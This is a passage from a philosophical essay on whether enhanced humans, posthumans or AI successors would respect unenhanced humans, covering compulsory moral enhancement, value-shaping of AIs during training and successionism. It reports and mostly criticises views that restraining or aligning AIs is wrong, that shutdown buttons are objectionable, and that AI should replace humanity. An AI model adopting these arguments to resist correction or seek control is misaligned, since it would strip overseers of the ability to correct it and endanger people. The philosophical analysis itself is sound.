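5. The enhanced would then be entitled to restrict normal adults' rights in order to protect them.

Wikler asks whether they would be within their rights and answers "In a word: yes", although Bostrom and Savulescu describe his answer as tentative and limited to certain circumstances. Wikler adds that humane regimes leave people as much free choice as possible while protecting them from serious or irremediable harm.

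He also distinguishes two views of what qualifies someone for full civic status. On the relative view it depends on how she compares with other people, while on the threshold view she only has to be capable enough, however clever the others are. The threshold view may protect unenhanced humans less than it seems to, because they could fall below the threshold even if nobody raised it.

Take a tenant who gets 99% of the decisions about her lease right, where any mistake could cost her her home. Say that a court lets people sign leases for themselves if they have at least an 80% chance of getting through a year without such a mistake. A present-day lease requires 12 of these decisions a year, so her chance is

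0.99^12 ≈ 0.89

and she passes. Enhanced people prefer leases that constantly renegotiate heating, insurance and repairs, which require 300 decisions a year. An enhanced tenant who gets 99.99% of them right has a chance of 0.9999^300, or about 97%. The unenhanced tenant has a chance of

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

She has lost no ability, and the court has not raised its standard, but she now needs a guardian.

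Guardians usually consent to treatment that would make a patient competent again, because she would then no longer need a guardian. In this case the treatment would be an implant, so a guardian who followed ordinary practice could have the patient enhanced against her will and regard this as the least restrictive way to help her.

One milder way to help would be to give her software that handled 290 of the decisions as well as an enhanced tenant would, leaving her to make the other 10. Her chance would then be 0.9999^290 × 0.99^10, or about 88%. She could also dismiss the software, which she could not do with a guardian. A regime that took Wikler's remark about free choice seriously ought to try this first.

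It also matters who made the leases difficult. If a town replaced its ramps with stairs, the resulting falls would hardly justify keeping wheelchair users at home. Wikler denies that people have a right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. He is surely right, since few people would abolish mortgages because some people cannot understand them. But those who benefit from a new arrangement may still owe something to those who can no longer cope, and rich successors could easily afford to offer a simple lease.

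### Where to set the standard of competence

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) answers Wikler by arguing that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict the liberties of normal people. This is a good reply as long as normal people remain competent, but Wikler's farm example puts that in doubt. The reply needs a standard of competence that does not rise as life becomes more complicated.

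English law contains both kinds of standard. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity, so the tenant would be free to sign a bad lease. But she must also be able to understand and weigh the information relevant to the decision, and with 300 changing terms she probably could not.

A large enough difference in ability might also be a reason by itself for successors not to apply the principle to us. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares rule by the wise with paternalism towards individuals, argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone. But this prohibition is probably not absolute, and taking over is plausibly justified when one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. Unenhanced adults could insist that their competence is not low, but they could not deny that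 a successor would do better, and by a wider margin than any human guardian ever has.

Like the successor that wanted to abolish suffering, enhanced citizens might treat a refusal as a symptom. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, describes how an unenhanced underclass could form in a liberal democracy even if genetic enhancements were safe, affordable and voluntary. People who distrusted governments, scientists and large companies would refuse them, as many refused the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, and would gradually fall behind. Bognar regards this resistance to evidence as irrational. He simply assumes that the state respects people's choices. Enhanced citizens would believe, perhaps correctly, that many of their neighbours had stayed unenhanced because of faulty reasoning, and some would want to correct it.

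Wikler ends by asking whether people should distrust self-appointed guardians, or whether they object only because this time the guardians would be in charge of them. Hanson turns this into a test by asking whether people who now think superior minds may run others' lives would accept the same from their enhanced descendants. The test is fair, and someone could pass it by supporting guardians only for people who cannot form or express a settled wish about how to live, since ordinary adults would not fall into that group however their surroundings changed. But they would then have to oppose some guardianships that courts impose today.

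### Nozick and McMahan on beings above humans

Even a successor that considered unenhanced adults competent might think they mattered less. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick summed up a common view as utilitarianism for animals and Kantianism for people. On this view, people may harm an animal if the total benefit is large enough, but may not do the same to a person. Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to humans as humans are usually thought to stand to animals. He noted that the common view leaves room for beings that others may sacrifice for something higher but never for their equals, and suggested that humans might be such beings.

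Ordinary moral experience cannot rule out this view. People learned that it is wrong to use one person for the benefit of others from cases in which the others were also people. Those cases would be the same whether humans have the highest moral status or rank one step below it.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) approaches the question through how people rank animals and one another. The usual reason for placing humans above animals is that humans have greater mental capacities. But some humans are born with capacities no greater than those of the higher animals, and most people think these humans are as inviolable as anyone else. McMahan explains that philosophers first brought them into the discussion to show that common beliefs about animals are inconsistent. Enhancement adds a further difficulty, because if greater capacities place humans above animals,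 much greater capacities might place enhanced beings above humans.

Basing status on species would avoid this and would also protect humans with severe impairments. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a prejudice in favour of fellow humans is acceptable in a way that racism and sexism are not. Savulescu, in his chapter of *Human Enhancement*, argues that Williams's defence fails. Even if it succeeds, it offers unenhanced humans little protection, because successors who were no longer human could claim the same right to prefer their own kind.

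### Agar's case for post-persons

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that beings of higher moral status than persons, which he calls post-persons, are possible but would be wrong to create. To explain how anyone could rank above persons if persons are already inviolable, he borrows an argument from McMahan. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant if this were the only way to stop its reactor from destroying a town. So saving some number of lives would justify killing an innocent person, but it might still be wrong to kill a post-person to save that number.

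Agar's main argument is inductive. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, can improve without limit. Since there are three levels from rocks to humans, he thinks there are probably more in the vast range above humans. He admits that this is a small sample, and it includes only one known step between beings that matter morally, from sheep to persons.

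Agar also explains why nobody can describe what would make someone a post-person. If the qualification is a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would already be a post-person. He concludes that people should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

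But a mathematician gains nothing by convincing Agar about decimals, whereas a post-person who concludes that it may use humans benefits from that conclusion. Requiring sincerity does not help much, because people often sincerely believe what suits them. A student can also check a mathematician's easier proofs before trusting the harder ones, but unenhanced humans would have no way to check a successor's most important moral claims. Nozick imagined visitors who say that they pass through every human stage of moral development in childhood and then through fourteen more, after which they can see that they may sacrifice humans. They cannot explain the later stages to us. He pointed out that a later stage may be worse than an earlier one, as senility is.

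Agar assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly and treat everyone else exactly as they deserve. He still expects them to harm people, because they would have chances to gain large benefits by sacrificing someone, which he calls supreme opportunities. At present, nobody may kill a person in a medical experiment, however useful the results. Agar considers two explanations for this. The first is that persons are capable of practical reasoning, which would still be true if post-persons existed. The second is that nobody involved has a higher status than the person killed, which would stop being true once post-persons were involved. He prefers the second because people already sacrifice things of lower status for the sake of those with higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or give rhesus monkeys painful and lethal diseases to find treatments for humans. Post-persons descended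 from humans might find humans just as useful for studying their own diseases. People could then complain about the earlier decision to create beings entitled to perform such experiments, but not about the experiments themselves.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that humans often mistreat monkeys, so the monkeys' present condition is a poor guide to life under post-persons who never mistreat anyone. Morality might require post-persons to compensate people enough to leave them no worse off, or the lives of post-persons might be good enough to outweigh the harm. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) accuses Agar of favouring mere persons. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that although ordinary humans might become less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of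 immunity need not get worse.

These are reasonable objections to the claim that creating post-persons would be wrong, but they do not restore the right to refuse. Suppose a post-person needs a man's brain for a month of experiments and compensates him with twenty extra years of healthy life. He may be better off overall, but if he refused beforehand, the post-person has still coerced him.

### Buchanan's threshold

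Agar was trying to refute Allen Buchanan, whose *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) presents personhood as a threshold with no higher moral status beyond it. On the accounts Buchanan has in mind, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, or that can hold others accountable and be held accountable. Once a being has the relevant capacity, how well it uses that capacity does not affect its moral status. An enhanced person would therefore reason better but have the same moral status.

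This explains why most people believe that they owe one another the same protections even though some reason much better than others. A surgeon may no more take a slow gardener's kidney without consent than a brilliant judge's. It also explains why the capacity matters. You can give the gardener your reasons and hear his objections, which you cannot do with a sheep, so you owe him a justification that he could assess. The judge might assess it faster and find more flaws, but you owe her the same thing. Buchanan grants that a failure of imagination does not prove that post-persons are impossible, but he finds the claim unconvincing without some account of what the higher threshold would be.

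Agar's reply uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a strong threshold makes any difference, whereas very large improvements above a weak one might, even though moderate ones don't. A language school, for example, puts students whose Spanish varies widely in the same intermediate class, but still has an advanced class. In the same way, all human adults could be equal members of one class even if there is a higher class that nobody has reached yet.

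That shows that equality among humans cannot settle the matter. But the school has an advanced class because advanced students need different lessons, and Agar has not said what different treatment a being would need merely because it reasoned better. He says the answer is beyond human understanding, but the same could be said in defence of any claim to a higher rank. On balance, Buchanan has the stronger argument, though partly because he puts the burden of proof on the other side.

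The philosopher Jesse Gray goes further and argues that the radically enhanced would rank below ordinary humans. Gray also attributes to Buchanan the worry that enhanced beings, whatever their rank, might have stronger interests than mere persons. A successor that could enjoy another thousand years of life might have more at stake in a scarce medicine than a man with forty years left, even if both had the same moral status. Equal status would still forbid the successor to take the man's organs, but it might not stop the successor from getting the medicine ahead of him. Savulescu's view points in the same direction. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, quotes him as saying that people might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" rather than continue the human line.

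### Who decides where the line is

Successors who reason well should arrive at the same threshold as Buchanan if it is a moral discovery. But if the people above the threshold set it by convention, stronger beings could set a higher one that we don't meet.

Buchanan's threshold seems to rest partly on fact and partly on judgment. Some beings can give and answer for reasons and others cannot, whatever anyone decides. A voting age of 18 is more arbitrary, because people change little on their eighteenth birthday. But somebody still has to judge that this capacity, and not some greater one, gives a being full moral status. A successor could accept every fact about human abilities and still disagree with that judgment. Whether it would be mistaken depends on whether moral realism is true, which is disputed, so the threshold reliably protects unenhanced humans only if some form of moral convergence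 is true.

Successors might also develop practices of accountability that humans could not fully join. Perhaps they would let one another inspect their motives directly, and trust a promise only after tracing everything that might lead the other party to break it. A human adult could take part only as a five-year-old does in a family argument, by giving reasons and listening to them without having the final say. The successors could then say that they had kept Buchanan's criterion and had merely learned what accountability involves.

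A five-year-old has full moral status, and her parents may not sell her kidneys, but they may have her vaccinated over her objections. Similarly, a threshold for full moral status that protects unenhanced humans from the experiments Agar describes could still leave them subject to the guardians Wikler describes. To be protected from both, unenhanced humans need successors to accept them as competent as well as persons.

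Successors would have one practical reason to keep the threshold for protection low. If mental capacity has no upper limit, as Agar argues, a post-person can expect to meet a being that exceeds it by as much as it exceeds humans. A rule that lets higher beings use lower ones would then let that being use the post-person, so the post-person has an interest in a rule that protects every being able to give reasons. A singleton that could prevent anything cleverer from appearing would not have this interest.

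### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights. He believes that all humans share an essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that posthumans could have dignity in both senses of the word: a moral status that includes an inalienable right to basic respect, and a kind of excellence that some people have much more of than others.

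Bostrom thinks that Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed amount, so that including posthumans would mean excluding someone else. History is evidence against this, because Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and people who are not white, and those who already had it did not lose it. Bostrom concludes that societies could extend it again to posthumans, and that people today can help by building institutions that recognise everyone who needs recognition, whether "flesh or silicon".

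Bostrom is right that recognising one group need not mean withdrawing recognition from another. But in most of his examples, people with power recognised people who had less, whereas successors would become more powerful than humans. The closest case in his favour is probably South Africa, where the black majority gained the vote in 1994 and the white minority kept its own. Even there, the majority was not more capable than the minority, and it had good reason to want the minority's cooperation. Bostrom's argument shows that humans can respect posthumans without giving up anything, but not that posthumans would respect humans.

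Posthumans could also confuse his two meanings of dignity in practice. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* argues that egalitarian ideals would face a profound challenge if people could reliably identify some of their fellow citizens as more moral by biological constitution. Posthumans who knew that they were wiser and kinder than humans could easily come to believe that they deserved more than equal respect, as aristocrats often did with less evidence of their own excellence.

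### A treaty against posthumans

Unlike Agar, who imagines an orderly transition, the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warn that posthumans might enslave or slaughter normal humans. Their 2002 article in the *American Journal of Law & Medicine* adds that normal humans might see posthumans as a threat and kill them first. Because of this "predictable potential for genocide", they regard experiments that could alter the species as potential weapons of mass destruction. They propose an international treaty that would ban human cloning and inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Annas and Andrews tie the ban to the species because they consider membership in it "central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights" (quoted in Hughes 2004, *Humanism for personhood*).

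Hughes rejects that reason. He holds that rights belong to persons, including any apes, posthumans and machines that qualify. Following John Locke, he defines persons as thinking beings that can consider themselves the same beings at different times. Unenhanced adults plainly qualify, but Hughes says that fetuses and brain-dead humans do not. A successor that inherited his criterion would therefore accept that being human is not enough to have rights, and would have to be satisfied with Locke's modest requirement.

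In *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes doubts that modified people would think of themselves as a new species, since people with pacemakers do not.

Reason's *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama that also discusses the three bioethicists, argues that political equality never depended on biology. It says that tyranny and slavery were common when everyone was unenhanced, and that liberal institutions have since increasingly restrained technologically superior groups from wiping out weaker ones. The history of tyranny and slavery is a strong answer to the idea that a shared genome protects people. But the paper's argument leaves unenhanced humans dependent on institutions, as Bostrom's argument about law did.

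The treaty would be hard to write. The bioethicist Eric Juengst, as Bostrom and Savulescu report, objects that a species changes with every birth and death. A strict ban on altering the species would cover nearly everything that affects the next generation's genes, and might even require everyone to reproduce by cloning. A looser ban, limited to the traits that define the species, would permit cloning and most genetic enhancements.

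Even a well-drafted treaty against inheritable changes would miss most of the possible successors, including uploads, artificial intelligences, and adults who enhanced themselves with implants that their children would not inherit. Its supporters can say that it restricts what parents do to their children, so it does not force anyone to stay as they are. They could not defend a ban on implants or uploading in this way, because it would forcibly keep willing adults from changing their own bodies and minds.

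## The view that successors should choose their own values

A transhumanist who rejects a treaty against posthumans but still fears coercive successors needs another safeguard. The obvious one is to ensure that whoever becomes powerful already rejects coercion. Engineers could build the principle into an artificial intelligence, and doctors could strengthen it in people before enhancing them. Some writers object that this would itself be coercion, because it decides what another mind will want without asking it. If they are right, the principle of non-coercion forbids the most direct way of getting successors to follow it. Its supporters would then have to let successors choose their own values, including values that permit coercing humans.

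### The loyalty implant

Yudkowsky made this objection on 25 February 1999, during his exchange with Bostrom. He defined freedom as the ability to make choices based on knowledge. A free woman can learn by examining the world, choose based on what she has learned, and act on her choice. Censorship interferes with her ability to learn, and prison interferes with her ability to act. The threat of prison interferes with her ability to choose, because she then does what will keep her out of jail instead of what she thinks she ought to do.

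Yudkowsky compared building loyalty into an AI with a government's ordering a loyalty implant for every child. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A loyalty implant makes a child's choices serve someone else's interests and stops her from choosing by her own knowledge.
2. The government has no right to do this to her. It orders the implants because it has the power.
3. A programmer who makes an AI loyal for his own benefit does the same thing to the AI.
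4. He has no better claim than the government. Yudkowsky asks what gave him a moral right to the AI, "aside from standing there".
5. So making the AI loyal is as wrong as ordering the implants.

The conclusion does not extend to non-coercion, which is a different value from loyalty. An AI that respected everyone's choices would not favour its programmer and might refuse his orders. A programmer could therefore accept all five steps and still build in non-coercion. Yudkowsky might answer that humans as a group would benefit at the AI's expense. But a rule against assault also benefits potential victims without turning everybody else into their servants.

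The third step is also doubtful. The implant overrides motives that the child already has or would have developed, whereas an AI that nobody has given any values has no motives to override. Bostrom pointed out in the same exchange that even a mind without emotions needs an aim to act on. Yudkowsky believed in a form of moral convergence in 1999, so he could see loyalty as preventing the AI from learning something it otherwise would. But even an AI that wanted only to do what is right would have to get that wish from somewhere, and it could not have chosen it on the basis of knowledge.

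Creating a mind does not fit Nozick's account of coercion, because nobody has a baseline before existing. It is not force either, because there is no will yet to overcome. So a programmer who decides what a new mind will want does not coerce it, though he may wrong it in other ways. If he made a mind that loved cleaning floors and gave it nothing else to do for a million years, many people would think he had treated it badly, even if it cleaned willingly.

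### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis made a similar complaint about humans in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in an essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Lewis imagined that science would one day let a single generation decide what all later generations valued. Later people might have wonderful machines, but the earlier generation would have decided how they used them. He called the few who decided the conditioners, and thought that humanity's conquest of nature would be their conquest of everyone else. Carlsmith points out that a worldwide democratic process would not remove the inequality. If a hundred people lived later for each person alive at the vote, about 1% of those affected would decide for the other 99%.

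Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and did not want later generations to invent their own values either. He thought teachers could pass the Tao on without tyranny because it bound them as well as their pupils. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. Conditioners who did not believe in the Tao would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. On this view, a transhumanist may teach a successor that coercion is wrong if he believes it is objectively wrong, but not if he merely prefers a world without it.

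Carlsmith replies that Lewis's standard would count ordinary parents as tyrants if they teach their children to share but do not believe in objective morality. He also thinks Lewis confuses altering a person with creating one person instead of another. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. A bystander can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. Diverting the boulder overrides nobody's wishes, because Alice does not exist. If she did, breaking into her house at night and rewiring her brain until she resembled Bob would be very different.

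In Carlsmith's view, Bob is also as free as anyone else. If he is given a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, his creator may know in advance that he will choose joy. But Bob can think about it for as long as he likes, and nothing prevents him from making paperclips except that he doesn't want to. Similarly, if a woman learned that a powerful being had created her because she would pursue her present goals, she would still be as able to leave her job as she was before. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even when earlier causes fully explain it. People who reject compatibilism may call Bob unfree, but they would have to say the same if chance had produced him, so they could not blame his creator for his lack of freedom.

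This is a good answer to the charge that designers enslave what they design, but it excuses too much if it is the only test. Carlsmith describes a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The copies would be as free as Bob, in the same sense, and as glad to exist, yet Carlsmith still regards this as tyranny over the future. A successor's later approval of its own values therefore does very little to justify them, since a successor that engineers built for conquest would also approve of its values.

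A better justification for building in non-coercion is that it protects other people. Parents teach a toddler not to bite mainly to protect other children, and they would be right to do so even if he would have been happier biting. The same reason applies more strongly to a mind that could overpower everyone on Earth, because nobody could restrain it later. This reason does not justify making the mind loyal to one company, or giving it its makers' religion or taste in music.

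### Upbringing and engineering

Philosophers dispute the comparison with children. Mark Walker, who proposes using genetic engineering to strengthen virtuous traits, argues that every objection to this applies equally to moral education. Since nobody thinks such objections rule out teaching children to be kind, he concludes that they do not rule out his project. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas denied that the two are alike. A girl whose parents pushed her to play the violin can later argue with them, work out how the pressure affected her, and give up the violin. If they chose her genes for musical talent, she cannot change them by arguing, and she may find it hard to think of herself as the sole author of her life. She and her parents could also never have exchanged roles, which Habermas thought would damage the equality between them. He accepted genetic changes that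 prevent severe disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would consent to them.

Habermas probably exaggerated how much designed genes would constrain a person. A woman with an engineered gift for music can become a plumber, and nobody chooses their own genes anyway. His point about equality is stronger, because Carlsmith shows that Bob is free but doesn't address whether Bob and his creator are equals. With successors, however, the inequality would soon reverse. Engineers have nearly all the power while they are building an AI and might have almost none a few years later. A mind that could read and rewrite its own values could also reject its makers' choices much more thoroughly than a person could reject designed genes.

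It would have to want to, of course. A successor that valued non-coercion for its own sake would ordinarily protect that value, as Gandhi refuses the murder pill, so access to its own code might make little difference. Engineers who took Habermas seriously could instead leave the value open to argument, as good parents do. Whether that would be safer for humans depends on how likely the engineers are to make a mistake. Imagine a 10% chance that they word the principle badly, for instance by leaving uploads unprotected. A successor that can never revise the principle gets it right 90% of the time. One that can revise it might correct half of such errors but drop a sound version 5% of the time, and would then get it right with a probability of

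0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

The two designs are almost equally good. If the chance of bad wording were 20%, the figures would be 80% for the fixed design and 86% for the open one. An engineer would then have a selfish reason to give a successor some of the freedom Yudkowsky demanded for it if he doubted his own wording, but not if he trusted his wording and feared the successor's reasoning.

Successors cannot choose all their own values, because choosing requires some values to begin with. Carlsmith makes this point about small children. There is probably no fact about what a toddler is at heart, though a parent might worry that he is a follower of Ayn Rand who would despise lessons in charity. Carlsmith describes the child as partly an agent and partly clay. If his parents teach him nothing, he will pick up values from playmates, television and chance. An AI whose makers declined to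 influence it would likewise get its values from accidents of its training and from whoever else wanted to shape it, and neither influence is more legitimate than its makers'.

### When training becomes alteration

None of this fully clears the engineers. When critics accuse them of planning to brainwash AIs, some reply that they are creating Bob and leaving Alice alone. Carlsmith thinks this reply might work for a program written from scratch without errors, but not for current methods. Engineers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting its network to change its behaviour and motivations. Partway through, it may develop preferences, including a preference to stay as it is. If training took 100,000 adjustments and settled preferences appeared after 60,000, the last 40,000 would alter an existing mind, perhaps against its will, and the engineers might not notice when that began. This is a problem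 only if the AI's wishes matter morally, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

Carlsmith does not conclude that changing an AI's values is always wrong, even if its wishes matter. He imagines someone who sees a Nazi about to shoot five children and has no bullets, only a dart containing a drug that will permanently make the man kind. Carlsmith thinks firing the dart is permissible, since shooting the man dead would have been. The dart is justified because the man is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from ours. It would be wrong to fire the same dart at a law-abiding woman who spends her days stacking boxes of paperclips in her garden. Carlsmith suggests a similar limit for AIs whose wishes matter. People may alter one so that it respects the basic boundaries that let everyone live together, especially if they have no other safe and peaceful option. They may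 not also turn it into an ideal servant if it wants to remain itself.

This limit permits roughly what a believer in non-coercion would need, and it fits More's exception for self-protection. But the Nazi has already raised his gun, whereas an AI in training has usually done nothing, so altering it is closer to detaining a man because of his personality. Builders can reduce this problem by doing as much as possible before they run the system. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that the builders of a superintelligence should have to make a strong case, before running it, that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. If they find a dangerous goal while nobody is there to object to its removal, they can remove it without forcing a change on anyone.

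### Compulsory moral enhancement

Enhanced humans raise a harder problem, because they exist before they become successors and have the right to refuse treatment. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu give the main argument for treating people even if they refuse. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups, so people care mostly about those close to them. They also argue that technology now lets a few individuals kill enormous numbers of people, and that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. They doubt that education and liberal democracy will be enough to prevent such harm. In the 2008 paper, they conclude that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like schooling, because those who most need it are the least likely to want it.

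Some invented numbers show how much depends on that last claim. Say that one person in a million would cause a global catastrophe if he could, which makes 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of obtaining the means and using them. That gives an average of

8,000 × 0.00001 × 100 = 8

catastrophes per century. A compulsory treatment that worked on 99% of people would reduce the average to 0.08, which means about an 8% chance of at least one. Now make the treatment voluntary. Even if 90% of the public accepted it, perhaps only 45% of the dangerous people would. More than 4,400 of them would remain dangerous, and the average would still be about 4.4.

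The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement would take away the "freedom to fall", a phrase he bases on *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made humans able to stand but free to fall. Harris sees no virtue in good behaviour that a person could not have avoided. Persson and Savulescu answer that someone made kinder by a drug is no less free than someone who was always kind. Thomas Douglas adds that reducing a man's racist aversions removes an obstacle to acting well without preventing him from acting badly. These answers resemble Carlsmith's argument about Bob and are about as convincing.

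These arguments concern how free a person is after the treatment, whereas the principle of non-coercion concerns how the person comes to receive it. If police officers dragged a man into a clinic, he could walk out as free as any naturally kind man, but they would still have coerced him. This would be true even if they knew the correct values. Carlsmith remarks that Christians need not endorse inquisitions, and that an objective morality need not permit anyone to hold people down and rewrite their brains until they accept it.

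In a 2012 paper in *The Monist*, Savulescu and Persson discuss a case that involves an actual loss of freedom. A computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts. It intervenes only when someone intends to do something seriously wrong, such as murder, and replaces that intention with another. They accept that this takes away some freedom but think preventing the crimes could be worth it. A successor could run such a machine and leave people alone for nearly all their lives. Parker Crutchfield goes further and argues that compulsory moral enhancement should be covert. Secrecy would prevent people from fearing or resenting the treatment, but also from objecting to it or appealing against it.

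Anyone who accepts compulsory treatment for dangerous humans also gives successors an argument for treating all of us. To a successor, unenhanced humans are poorly informed, quick to form hostile groups, and armed with nuclear weapons. The successor could run the calculation above with its own figures and conclude that everyone needs treatment. Persson and Savulescu might welcome that if the treatment actually made people better. A practical objection is that a review of seven interventions cited by supporters of moral enhancement concluded that none works well enough to be feasible. Governments today therefore have little to impose, but successors could presumably develop something better.

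A less drastic safeguard would be for clinics to refuse to raise anyone's abilities above a certain level unless she also accepted a treatment that strengthened her aversion to coercing people. On Sandberg's version of morphological freedom, nobody has to help her enhance herself, so a single clinic that sets this condition wrongs nobody. But the condition works only if every clinic applies it, because those who want power will go to one that doesn't. If the state forbids all clinics to enhance her without the extra treatment, it is forcibly keeping her as she is until she agrees to change her motives. Supporters can compare the condition to a driving licence, which the law requires because bad drivers endanger others, but a driving test checks what a person can do and does not alter what she wants. Those who hold the principle of non-coercion would have to treat the condition as an exception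 for self-protection, and accept that a successor might claim the same exception.

### Successionism in its holders' terms

Some people conclude that if artificial minds should be free from human control, humans should eventually let them take over. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes its supporters as seeing AI as our rightful heir. Because AIs might become morally better than people, these supporters think it is wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values, and would give them control of the world even if humans then died out.

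The view's family imagery comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to inherit human culture instead of human genes and to grow far beyond their makers, who would fade away like aged parents. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports a similar view from Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton thinks succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it, although the machines may "displace us from existence". In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether any parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing.

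The philosopher Derek Shiller reaches a similar conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to make the world significantly better for future generations if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. Humans may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including traits that would give those beings much better lives than ours. Shiller concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to such beings.

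The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that a successor must be worthy of taking humanity's place. According to a *Wired* report, partly reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he told guests at his "Worthy Successor" symposium in San Francisco that advanced AI should aim to produce an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. David Shapiro, a former believer who now disagrees, describes Faggella's central idea of "potentia" as something like the spark of life in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Shapiro takes him to mean that people have a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

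Supporters do not always make clear whether they want humans to lose control or to disappear. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the short program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace the human species. But humans could create a superintelligence that spread through the galaxy and still go on living on Earth. They could lose control and keep every freedom that the principle of non-coercion protects, at least if those in control respected the principle.

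### Replacement by consent and by force

In the FAQ, Bostrom writes that transhumanists hold that "people are not disposable", and that it would be wrong to let existing people die unnecessarily to make room for better ones. The aim is to give humans the option of becoming posthuman, not to replace them with superior beings. This protects individuals but not the species, so the FAQ's position would allow humanity as we know it to end if everyone freely chose to become posthuman or to have no children. The word "unnecessarily" also leaves room for a successor to claim that some replacement was necessary.

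Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the usual focus on AI hides how widespread the wish for replacement is. In Torres's account, many people in Silicon Valley who reject succession by machines still want posthumans to take over from our biological species, and want to become those posthumans themselves, for example by uploading. Torres criticises both kinds of succession. The criticism is fair if it concerns what would happen to people who did not want to be transformed, but a transhumanist who uploads herself and leaves her neighbours alone replaces only herself.

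Successionists who argue that an AI may choose its own values because nobody has the right to impose values on another mind must also accept that the AI has no right to impose its values on humans. Sutton's comparison with children supports this. Most parents would not want a button that could turn off their son, but if he came to kill them, they would want the police to stop him. His freedom to lead his own life does not include a right to take their house. People who accept non-coercion could not gladly prefer a successor that replaced people by force, so for them it would also fail Faggella's test.

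Shiller can avoid the inconsistency because his argument rests on how good the artificial lives would be, not on anyone's freedom. He can still hardly defend force, since being killed or sterilised would not be a small loss. His proposal is most naturally read as meaning that people would stop having children. That would be a very large loss for many couples, and it would be necessary only if artificial beings could not use resources beyond Earth.

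Extinction by consent would also be hard to complete. Let 95% of 8 billion people decide to have no children, and let the other 400 million grow in number by 0.5% a year. The population would be back to 8 billion after

ln 20 / ln 1.005 ≈ 600 years

Anyone who insisted on complete replacement would eventually have to stop families who still wanted human children from having them. A successionist who accepted only voluntary replacement would have to let humans continue alongside their successors for as long as some people wanted to.

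People can also consent to giving up control because they see no alternative. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He says he would prefer something else, but that this would be much better than everyone dying. That comparison is hard to dispute, but if companies like his are creating the danger, people would be accepting permanent rule to escape a threat the companies helped create, which is not real consent. Consent to a handover would mean much more if people could refuse it and still expect to live.

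## Whether a principle survives a change in the concepts it uses

A successor could accept the principle of non-coercion, count unenhanced humans among those it protects, intend to obey it, and still be unsure what it required. The principle took its meaning from a world in which each person has one body and one stream of thought, which nobody else can read or copy. A successor that no longer understood the world in this way would have to decide what "person", "consent" and "threat" now referred to. Goal preservation would not settle this, because the successor would be preserving a principle whose meaning had become unclear.

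### De Blanc's corridor

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* illustrates the problem with the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Suppose she had wanted above all to do God's will. She has not decided to care about something else, but her ontology, or model of what exists, no longer includes God, so she has to work out again what she wants.

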